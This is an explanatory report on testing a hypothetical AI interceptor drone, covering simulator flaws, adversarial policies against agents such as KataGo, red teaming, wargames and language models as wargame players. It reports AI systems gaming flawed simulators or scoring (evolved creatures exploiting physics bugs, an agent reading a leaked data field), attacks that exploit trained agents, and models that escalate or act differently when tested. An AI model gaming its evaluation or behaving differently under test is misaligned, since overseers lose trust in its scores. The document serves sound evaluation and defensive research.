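Suppose the interceptor can approach low or high. The low approach wins 90% of engagements in haze and 60% in clear air, while the high approach wins 60% in haze and 90% in clear air. If haze and clear air are equally common, each approach wins 75% overall. A developer who trains in one randomly chosen condition will get a policy that wins 90% in training, which overstates its overall win rate by 15 points. With ten randomly chosen conditions, the expected win rate in training falls to about 79%, and with a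 hundred to about 76%.

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings at random throughout training, so that a policy is less likely to rely on an error in any one of them. Each engagement might use a different drag, battery weight, camera range and motor delay. A policy that works only at one exact value of drag then loses too often for training to favour it. Muratore and colleagues give a rule for deciding when to stop training. They draw new settings, train a fresh policy on them, and compare it with the existing policy on those same settings. If the fresh policy does much better, the existing one depends too heavily on the settings it has seen, and training continues with a larger number of settings. The method produced policies that worked without further training on two real laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart.

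Their guarantee assumes that the real world resembles one of the random draws. If the simulator leaves out the wake, varying the drag won't add it, so the interceptor would still learn to attack from behind. Varying the drag also wouldn't correct a fault in the code that scores hits. *PGDG* (2026) describes a physical two-armed robot handling cardboard boxes that the simulator treated as rigid. Real cardboard gives way at the surface and edges, and slipping was the most common failure. Varying the friction might make a policy more careful, but the simulated boxes would still be rigid.

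The ranges can also be wrong. If training varies the camera's detection range between 700 and 900 metres, it won't prepare the drone for dusk, when the real camera's range is only 300 metres. Very wide ranges have a drawback too, because the policy may perform worse in likely conditions in order to cope with unlikely ones. And since the method maximises an average, a drone with an 80% win rate across all settings may win only 40% of the time in strong wind. The army should ask for the results at each end of every range.

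### Auditing the interceptor's wins

The interceptor has 180 more wins than it needs, so auditors don't have to confirm every win, as long as they find any error that could account for 180 of them.

1. **Replay winning runs.** Reviewers should watch a random sample with a pilot and an engineer in the room. If 180 of the 900 wins are false, 14 replays have a 96% chance of including at least one, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. Software can then sort all 900 wins by manoeuvre. Any manoeuvre that accounts for more than 180 wins could sink the drone by itself, so it goes to the top of the list for the remaining steps.

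2. **Rerun the engagements in an independently built simulator.** A fall from 90% to 78% over 1,000 runs would be far too large to be chance. It wouldn't show which simulator is wrong, but engineers could compare the engagements where the two disagree. If the army has an older interceptor with a known live record, it should run that one's software in both simulators as well. A similar check, running a policy already known to walk, was among the best predictors of which simulators were useful in Singh's study.

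3. **Change the settings slightly.** The time step is a good place to start because reality doesn't have one. If halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds changes the win rate much, numerical error is affecting the result. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots that evolved very small bodies because the simulator used longer time steps for them. Their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out again hard enough to move them along. Other settings, such as drag and camera delay, should vary within their measured uncertainty. A sudden collapse in the win rate suggests that the policy depends on an exact value, though some real manoeuvres are delicate too.

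4. **Remove suspect features.** Engineers can blank the simulated camera. If the interceptor still wins often, it isn't finding attackers by sight and may have learned their fixed routes. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated creatures seemed to learn which foods were poisonous while ignoring nearly everything they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so they only had to alternate between eating and not eating. The leak can also be in the software around the simulator. In *CausalGame* (2026), an AI agent identified a hidden trap from the name of one data field, and the team had to mask the names that gave the answer away.

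5. **Score the drone once on a withheld simulator.** The company must never train on this simulator or see its results while choosing a version. If its errors are unrelated to those of the company's simulator, the drone from the earlier example should score about 77.5% on average. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both teams used the same camera measurements, half the inflation remains and the expected score is about 84%. If the company submits all 100 versions and keeps the best, the optimiser's curse returns.

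6. **Reproduce the key manoeuvres live.** This doesn't require full engagements. The flight that the assurance case lacked, behind a target drone, would show how far the wake pushes the interceptor off course. Engineers should also check the motors and airframe for strain, because of cases like the tokamak.

An audit that finds a false win usually leads to another round of correction, training and auditing. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, the algorithm found a result that violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. For the interceptor, adding a wake to the simulator means training the policy again, and the new policy may exploit another error. The army should plan for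 several rounds and reserve for the last one a withheld simulator, or at least part of one, that was not used in earlier rounds.

Developers can also restrict what the policy can do, which leaves it less room to exploit errors in the simulator. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish whose policy could adjust only a handful of swimming parameters, so the simulator only had to be right about the movements those parameters could produce. The project never tried an unrestricted policy on the real fish, so it doesn't show how much the restriction helped. For the interceptor, the equivalent might be a limit on how quickly its commands can change, or a ban on approaching from directly behind.

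Another option is to measure where the simulator fails and steer training away from those areas. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) introduces a method in which engineers try a few behaviours on the real robot and use the results to fit a model that predicts how well simulation and reality will agree for others. The search then favours behaviours that score well in simulation and that the model predicts will transfer. The army would have to pay for live flights during development instead of only at the end, but it would find out about the wake before the company had trained 100 drones on flight paths that pass through it.

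## Testing against an opponent that adapts

Even in a perfect simulator, the interceptor's 900 wins would show only how it performs against the attackers that the company chose. Those wins could consist of 873 from 900 engagements in which the attackers flew straight at the depot (97%) and 27 from 100 engagements in which they turned sharply just before contact (27%).

An enemy who works this out will stop flying straight. If every attacker makes the late turn, the interceptor wins 27% of its engagements with the same software and physics. The win rate falls below the army's 72% once more than about 36% of attackers turn late. The checks for simulator errors would not catch this problem, because all 1,000 simulated results are correct.

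### Best response and exploitability

Let π be the interceptor's control policy, σ an enemy strategy, and w(π, σ) the chance that the interceptor wins when the two meet. A test against a fixed mix of opponents, in which strategy σ appears with probability p(σ), measures the average

W(π) = Σ p(σ) w(π, σ).

The best response to π is the strategy that does the most damage to it:

b(π) = argmin_σ w(π, σ).

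After the enemy finds this strategy, the win rate is w(π, b(π)). In the example, W is 90% and w(π, b(π)) is 27%.

Exploitability compares that worst case with the best guarantee any policy could offer. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall for one player as

δ(π) = w* − w(π, b(π)), where w* = max_π′ min_σ w(π′, σ),

and average it over both players. Suppose the best possible interceptor would win 75% of engagements against either tactic. Then w* is 75%, and the company's interceptor falls short of it by 48 percentage points. But the better interceptor would score only 75% in the company's simulator, so a company that chose by simulated win rate would reject it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about games such as poker, where tests against fixed opponents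 can reward brittle agents.

A computer can calculate an exact best response in a small game, but air combat has far too many strategies for that, so testers train an attacker instead. They freeze the system under test so that it doesn't change while the attacker learns, which lets them use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a strategy that beats it. The true worst case is at least as bad as anything this attacker finds. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers in two small games where they could calculate the exact answer, and the attackers found between 86% and nearly 100% of the exploitability.

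### An opponent that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The runner had practised against past versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

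The attacker was exploiting how the runner reacted to what it observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the attacker's success. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the attacker, but it did worse against the normal blocker.

Retraining the runner cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Such attacks did poorly in a sumo game between four-legged robots, whose simpler bodies gave the attacker fewer ways to confuse its opponent.

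### The attack on KataGo

These robots were clumsy, and a much stronger system might not have had such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. With about 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

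The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its internal settings. Their first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers added a hand-written rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. So they trained a second attacker against the patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring.

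This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it still loses to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so a system's estimate of its own chances cannot be relied on to warn of defeat.

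KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had used it, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. If the interceptor's supporters point to thousands of wins against ordinary opponents, the army should remember that the system could still have weaknesses nobody has found.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. They alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, over nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original network design caused the vulnerability.

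| Program under attack | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | Another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
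| Vision-transformer program | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Both forms of retraining worked well against attacks KataGo had already faced. After nine rounds of retraining, it lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, still beat it. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a human can learn to avoid quite easily.

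The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 search steps, the newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current versions of KataGo.

Later work on other games has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers trained against frozen agents for the fighting game Street Fighter, and concludes that it is hard to produce agents that nobody can exploit with existing methods. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that attackers earned less per round when trained against more advanced versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Further training can therefore reduce exploitability, and testers can measure the improvement.

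### Drones that chase a learning target

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the interceptor's case. Teams of three simulated drones tried to catch a fourth in a net within ten seconds. One team trained only against an evader that followed a fixed rule, flying away from its pursuers and from the walls. Another trained against a growing pool of learned evaders, with the hardest ones appearing most often. Each test pairing ran for 10,000 engagements.

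| Pursuers' training | Catch rate against the fixed-rule evader | Catch rate against the learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule evader only | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| Pool of learned evaders | 88.1% | 88.4% |

The first team lost mostly because its pursuers crashed, which happened in 84% of engagements with the learned evader. That evader hadn't trained against this team, so 3.5% may not be the team's worst case. The 88.4% may not be the worst case for the other team either, because its pursuers and the evader came from the same training process. A new evader trained against the frozen pursuers might do much better.

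The experiment was also harder for the pursuers than a real attack because the evader only had to survive for ten seconds, whereas an attack drone has to reach the depot, which limits how much it can dodge. But the pursuers' task was easier in that they always knew exactly where the evader was, and the evader had to stay near the middle of the arena.

Training against an opponent that learns can also make a drone worse against simple ones. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) reports one-on-one tests in which a standard guidance rule caught 97.5% of hovering targets in a large arena. A pursuer trained against a learning evader caught only 20.7% of them, though it did better than the standard rule against the learned evader. The researchers suspect that the pursuer had rarely met a stationary target in training. A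 test agency therefore needs to keep ordinary attackers in the test when it adds adaptive ones.

### Running the test

For the interceptor, the agency could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze one version of the interceptor's software and hardware.

2. Set the attackers' goal and limits. They should earn their reward for reaching the depot, and their speed, range and turning ability should stay within what intelligence staff think the enemy could build. Attackers can exploit simulator errors too. In Gavin and Bronz's arena, evaders quickly learned to hug the walls because the pursuers avoided them, and the researchers had to add a penalty for it. A depot has no such walls.

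3. Give different attackers different knowledge. Some should learn only whether each attack succeeded. Others should have a copy of the interceptor to practise against, as an enemy would after capturing one. Access made a large difference in Go, where the ring attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other programs that it had never trained on.

4. Give them different budgets, for example 1%, 5% and 25% of the computing power that trained the interceptor. The comparison between two systems can depend on this. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), some agents for the strategy game Diplomacy were less exploitable than an older one when attackers had a small budget, but the picture was less clear with the best attackers the researchers found.

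5. Start some attackers from scratch and others from earlier successful ones. Tseng and colleagues found a completely different attack on KataGo by starting from an early version of the ring attacker instead of the finished one.

6. Add a human red team, meaning people who play the enemy and try to beat the system. A learned attacker can use only the actions that the simulator offers, while a pilot might suggest decoys, smoke or an attack at sunset. The agency should agree in writing that the team may depart from the script, because organisers can be tempted to rein in a red team that is winning, as critics say happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American wargame.

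7. Rerun the worst attack in fresh engagements, then try it live. The lowest of many noisy scores is too low on average, which is the optimiser's curse in reverse. If 100 attackers each flew 50 engagements against an interceptor that really won 75% against all of them, the lowest score would be around 60%. For the live part, Gavin and colleagues flew a real pursuer against a simulated evader in an indoor arena, which let the target manoeuvre freely without risking a second aircraft.

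8. Report the worst case found and the effort that went into finding it. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure weakness can be just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The difference is how hard an opponent has to work.

A useful report on the interceptor might read:

> We tested flight software 2.3 in simulator version 4.1. The interceptor won 90% of engagements against scripted attackers. Attackers that learned only whether each attack succeeded reduced its win rate to 27% within 200 attempts. Attackers with a copy of the interceptor reduced it to 22%, using 5% of the computing power used to train the interceptor. Four pilots reduced it to 31% in three days. Three of the 20 training runs never reduced the win rate below 80%.

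The company will probably want to retrain the interceptor against the attackers that beat it, and it should. The agency then has to train new attackers, because the old ones will be easier for the retrained interceptor to beat. The agency should also keep the old attackers for later tests, since the interceptor may forget how to beat them as training continues. The drone experiments in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) test pursuers against evaders from 13 generations of training, and the results for one training method are consistent with this kind of forgetting.

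### When the search finds nothing

If every attacker fails, the interceptor may be hard to beat, or the search for a winning attacker may have been poor. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against versions of a chess program saved at different stages of its training. The attackers beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. But the chess program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a well-known chess engine, so opponents that could beat it plainly existed. The researchers believe the search failed because the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

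During the nine rounds of retraining in Go, three of the intermediate versions also looked unusually robust. But the attacker from the final round beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Repeated searches can still miss a weakness. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding a weakness that exists, ten independent runs would all miss it about 11% of the time. Runs that use the same algorithm and simulator aren't independent, so the chance that they all miss it is probably higher.

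The agency can measure how well its search finds weaknesses by planting one in a copy of the interceptor, such as a blind spot on one side, without telling the people who train the attackers. If they find it in nine runs out of ten, failing to find a weakness in the real version is stronger evidence that none exists. That evidence is strongest for weaknesses similar to the planted one, and the search provides no evidence about tactics that the simulator can't represent.

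### Models of foreign forces go out of date

All these attackers need realistic limits, which must come from people who study the enemy. In the United States, the military services' intelligence centres, such as the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, analyse foreign equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on simulated enemies, but it can judge a model only against what it knows at the time.

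Some parts of the model stay accurate longer than others. A top speed measured from a captured drone stays correct for that type until the enemy modifies it, but the drones' usual route and height can change overnight. The interceptor's arrival also complicates its evaluation, because all earlier observations describe an enemy who had no reason to avoid it.

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how quickly an opponent can adapt. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, had hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt said a new weapon was most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared, and that a radio lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming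 or replacing. During 2024, Russian units responded to radio jamming by starting to use drones that their operators steered through a long optical fibre, which jamming can't affect.

Patt's figures are rough, and Excalibur's weakness was unusually easy to exploit because it relied on satellite signals, which are faint and easy to jam. The interceptor finds its target with its own camera, so jamming alone may not stop it. But the attacker can add a late turn just by changing its software. An army that takes six months to accredit a simulator could easily end up with a validated model of tactics the enemy has abandoned. It should put an expiry date on the simulated win rate and have intelligence staff update the mix of tactics every few weeks.

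### Enemies with limited information and time

A fair objection to worst-case testing is that no real enemy has the advantages of the researchers who attacked KataGo. They could play an enormous number of games against a copy that never changed, and each loss used up only computing time. An enemy loses a drone in each failed attack and may never learn why it failed. The company can also change the interceptor while the enemy is still studying it. On this view, 27% is too pessimistic, and rejecting every system with an exploitable weakness would leave the depot with no interceptor.

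The objection is right about difficult attacks like the ring in Go, which took a great deal of computing power to discover, but it is much weaker for simple ones. An enemy could learn which tactic to use with twenty drones, by sending ten straight in and ten with a late turn. It would probably lose all of the first ten and get about seven of the others through.

Attacks also become easier to carry out once someone has found them. An expert Go player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. An enemy might likewise find a weakness by training against a captured interceptor, then use a briefing to teach every drone crew how to exploit it.

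The army therefore needs to estimate how quickly the enemy will learn and how quickly the company can respond. Suppose the enemy attacks at a steady rate and the interceptor's real win rate is 90% until the enemy discovers the late turn, 27% until the company fixes the problem, and 90% again afterwards. If the enemy takes ten weeks to discover the turn, the company has four weeks to fix the problem, because ten weeks at 90% and four at 27% average 72%. If the enemy takes only two weeks, the company has less than six days.

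## What wargame results can and cannot support

The people fighting over a depot have far more choices than an attacker trained by machine. An enemy commander can send decoys first or wait until the guards change shifts, and the soldier who authorises launches can hesitate. Militaries study such choices in wargames. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses a definition by Peter Perla, an American analyst and game designer, which in slightly shortened form says that a wargame is a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual forces, and in which the decisions of players on opposing sides shape events and respond to them.

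### How a wargame works

Suppose the army plays a wargame about its depot. Officers play the defenders, called Blue, in one room, and drone pilots play the attackers, called Red, in another. Each side learns only what its own sensors and scouts would report, then writes down its orders. Umpires, called control, compare the orders and decide what happens, using dice, a computer or their own judgement. They tell each side what it would now know, and the next turn begins.

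Red sends ten cheap, unarmed decoys, followed by six armed drones. Blue has 12 interceptors and can't tell decoys from armed drones, so the duty officer launches one at each of the first 12 aircraft to arrive. Even if the interceptors win 90% of their engagements, they will stop on average only 1.8 of the six armed drones, or 30%. The company's simulator could not have revealed this problem, because each of its engagements begins with one interceptor already in the air against one real attacker.

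Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, distinguishes wargames from other simulations by the kind of uncertainty each can handle. Engineers can calculate a propeller's thrust and, if they have wind records, simulate random gusts. Wargames suit problems in which the outcome depends on an opponent's choices, or which nobody understands well enough to write down as equations. Rubel calls the knowledge they produce "indicative", meaning that a game can show what might happen and what might cause it, but can't prove anything.

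One reason is that most wargames are played only once. Rubel describes a class at the Naval War College in which a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after a run of lucky dice rolls. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the chance of five in a row was 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the class had simulated the battle thousands of times, this result would have been an obvious outlier, but they played it only once.

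What a wargame's result can support also depends on how its moves are judged. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine the outcome of every move. The result can be informative if those rules represent reality well. In a freely assessed game, the umpires decide, and they sometimes choose outcomes that lead to the situation the sponsor wants the players to face next. That can be a sensible way to look for gaps in a plan, but Rubel says such games cannot be used to see "who would win".

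Players also take more risks than commanders responsible for real lives. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost groups of amphibious ships, which carry landing troops, because they left them in exposed positions.

### Should wargames be repeatable?

Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that wargames are powerful because players live through a story that their own decisions help to create, which is closer to real experience than reading a report. On this view, a game mainly produces better-prepared players, so an official who sees only the final score misses most of the game's value.

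Experimental wargamers want results that other people can check, so they run the same game with many groups and change one feature at a time. Perla has also worked on this kind of game, and in 2002 he and two colleagues wrote a report on Scud Hunt, a Naval War College experiment on command and shared awareness. Rubel accepts that repeated runs of simple games can produce valid statistical data about command, because the players really communicate and make decisions even though the combat is imaginary.

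For the interceptor, the army could ask 40 teams to defend the same depot against the same raid, and give half of them a screen that marks likely decoys. If the time teams take to authorise a launch has a standard deviation of 20 seconds within each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 18-second difference between the group averages. An attacker flying at 45 metres per second covers 810 metres in that time, so the result could affect where the army puts its sensors.

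Once an open wargame has turned up a problem, such as slow authorisation, a small repeated game is a good way to measure it. For games meant for discovery, though, the objection that replication removes what makes them worth playing seems right. To keep the runs comparable, the organisers have to fix the scenario and limit the players' options. A Red player who thinks of something new then becomes a nuisance, even though finding new ideas may have been the best reason to invite people.

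Counting results across unrelated games is much less useful. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same class sink. In one, the umpires assessed the ships' defences carefully, while in the other they sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff handled the reports. Anyone who added up the losses would wrongly conclude that the ships were vulnerable. Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, told Gordon in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that even a single game can leave people with different lessons.

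### Millennium Challenge 2002

The argument over Millennium Challenge 2002 shows how much wargame results depend on the umpires. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, Congress required the experiment, and more than 13,500 military personnel took part at 25 locations. It was meant to assess the Rapid Decisive Operations concept. The experiment combined simulated and real forces, which caused much of the trouble.

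In Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game set in 2007, Blue was an American task force. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the Red commander, a rogue general in the Middle East. He criticized the game in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon agreed to declassify part of the report only after an 11-year review, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

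Blue issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper, who commanded Red, decided that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first with ships, aircraft and missiles together. He knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields could use flashing lights instead of radio. In the simulation, the attack sank the Blue fleet.

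Control reset the ship losses, ruling that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that control had based its numbers on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

**What control then restricted.** According to Van Riper's report:

- Red could not start major attacks at night, and under one version of the rule Blue could.
- From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.
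- Control had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could bomb them, and planned to switch off the rest if that didn't work.
- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons.
- Control scripted the surrender of Red's forces on two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough strength to attack all four.
- When Blue couldn't find the Red commander, control scripted his location each day until Blue killed him as planned.

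General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the experiment in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the real ships had to stay in approved lanes near the shore, and that the software had moved the simulated fleet to match. This put Blue's ships in plain sight of Red instead of beyond the horizon, where the navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking commercial traffic.

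As for the later restrictions, the real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, Blue would have waited or gone elsewhere, and there was no time for either. Kernan said the organisers had not decided the results in advance.

Van Riper's report partly answers the point about faulty models. A retired naval officer had assessed the damage, and he later learned that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, Blue lost only one ship fewer. But his recount didn't correct the two faults Kernan described. Nobody can say how many ships a real attack would have sunk, so both the original result and control's figure of four are poor evidence of how vulnerable a real fleet was.

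The game still showed that a new intelligence process had failed to warn Blue's staff of the attack, which was useful to know whether Red sank four ships or the whole fleet. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment's design, said the staff had "absolutely no idea" that the attack was coming, although Blue's commander sensed it.

Refloating the fleet was reasonable, because stopping in the first few days would have wasted the time of thousands of people, but using the later victories as evidence is a problem. Kernan said one raid was meant to test how quickly commanders could plan, not whether they would win, and a scripted raid can test planning speed. Van Riper objected to using another scripted operation as evidence for the new intelligence process, because the exercise controllers had given Blue the information directly and linked it to the intelligence database afterwards. A spokesman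 for Joint Forces Command said the game had properly validated all the major concepts. Kernan was more careful, putting forward only two of the four main concepts and saying the others needed more work.

Umpires are sometimes right to reverse a result. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) compares Millennium Challenge with the Japanese navy's wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese carriers to avoid offending their superiors. Rubel defends the umpires' decision to restore a carrier, because the dice had given a hit to high-level bombers, which rarely hit ships. He thinks the planners' real mistake was to ignore a question raised during the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. American carriers did this in the real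 battle, and Japan lost four carriers.

### The audit of Pentagon wargaming

Cash's directorate had developed the concepts that Millennium Challenge tested, and his office had designed the experiment. Two decades later, GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that similar conflicts of interest remained a risk. Officials told the auditors that organisers can design a wargame to reach a conclusion chosen in advance, to avoid embarrassing a sponsor or to win another contract. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor was using a wargame to suggest buying systems that it sold. The army should therefore not let the interceptor's manufacturer run the depot wargame.

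Officials also said that a single wargame should never justify a major decision, and that wargames don't show which weapons to buy or how many. However, GAO quotes joint military guidance that wargames and experiments "provide evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The guidance refers to the combined results of several wargames and experiments, but a programme office could easily quote it in support of a single wargame.

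GAO's other findings were more mundane, though they affect how far outsiders can check a game:

- Organisations used ten different guides to good wargaming. The guides shared 13 principles, but none of the military services had standard training or qualifications for the people who run games.
- Different organisations kept their records in systems that didn't regularly share data. Some wargaming officials didn't know that the Pentagon's central repository existed.
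- Outside organisers often couldn't get the classified information they needed, which made some games less realistic.

An official who reads about a successful wargame may have no practical way to find out whether an earlier one had the opposite result.

The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed three, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for their wargaming staff. The seven still open include similar standards for the Army and Marine Corps, a department-wide system for sharing data, and an assessment of the risks of relying on outside organisers. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no update on these measures.

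### Language models as players

Wargames are rare partly because experts are busy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that planners could run many more games with language models, the programs behind chatbots, than with people. But it is hard to know whether the models would make the same choices as people.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 turns, with options that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The games had no human players, so the study couldn't show whether people would have done the same.

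In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison. They had 214 national security experts play a US–China crisis in teams, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. The simulated teams broadly resembled the human ones, but they differed significantly in individual actions and their discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the models' choices. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for human players, because a wargame's organisers choose players for their different experience and temperament.

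Newer models reason more impressively about strategy. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Real leaders have sometimes backed down, as when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne concludes that such simulations are a powerful tool, but only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

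Models' choices can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording the prompt for a crisis, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. In another, by Touchent, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A model may also behave differently in a test than in a game, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates.

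This sensitivity can be useful because it gives designers some control. *Managing Escalation* reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame. But a designer who can make Red less escalatory with a few sentences can also make it easier to beat.

Running more games with the same model and prompt won't correct a systematic error, such as never withdrawing. The army should at least vary the model and the wording, and compare some of the games with games played by people. These studies also concern national leaders in a crisis, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would imitate a drone crew or a tired duty officer.

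A model can more safely suggest options for Red. If it proposes 50 ways to attack the depot and 45 are silly, someone who knows the enemy can discard those in an afternoon. The other five are worth testing even if no human enemy would have thought of them in the same order or as often.

### Using a wargame in the interceptor's case

The argument for fielding the interceptor rests on five premises, and a wargame helps with some much more than others.

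| Premise | What a wargame can contribute |
|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate in the conditions that matter | Conditions that it should cover, such as smoke from a burning depot, but no measurement of its accuracy |
| It stays accurate for the interceptor's own behaviour | Almost nothing, because nobody flies |
| The simulated opponents represent real ones | Enemy options that the developer left out, such as decoys |
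| The score measures what users need | Ways to lose the depot while winning most engagements |
| The tested version is the fielded version | Nothing |

A wargame can also expose problems that arise before the point where the company's simulated engagements start. Blue's officers might launch at a friendly drone returning to the depot, or two of them might each assume that the other has permission to authorise a launch. If they use the real communications equipment and procedures, these are real command failures, even though the attack is imaginary.

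Each discovery then needs its own test. After the decoy attack, the army could add decoys to the simulator and run a live trial to find out whether soldiers can tell them from armed drones. If authorisation takes a minute in the game, testers should time it again with real sensors and a real target drone. At 45 metres per second, the drone would fly 2.7 kilometres in that minute.

Blue's win count cannot show that the system meets the army's 72% requirement, because the requirement is about single engagements and the games measure whether the depot survives. The count is also imprecise. If Blue saved the depot in eight of ten games, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would run from 44% to 97%, even if the games were independent and the players and umpires perfectly realistic.

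Counting single engagements within the games would be worse. The umpires need a probability that an interceptor hits its target, and the obvious source is the company's simulator. If they use its 90%, the interceptors will win about 90% of the dice rolls, however badly the real drone flies. An official who treats this as independent support counts the simulator's result twice. The assurance case should use the wargame as a source of defeaters, which are reasons the 90% might not hold over a real depot.

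## What happened when systems moved from simulation to the field

Several systems with strong simulated records have gone on to fly, race or fight in the real world. Air combat is the most detailed case, because since 2020 the US military has taken AI pilots from a simulated contest into real fighter jets. Officials have published far more about the simulated wins than about the real ones.

### Five wins against an F-16 pilot

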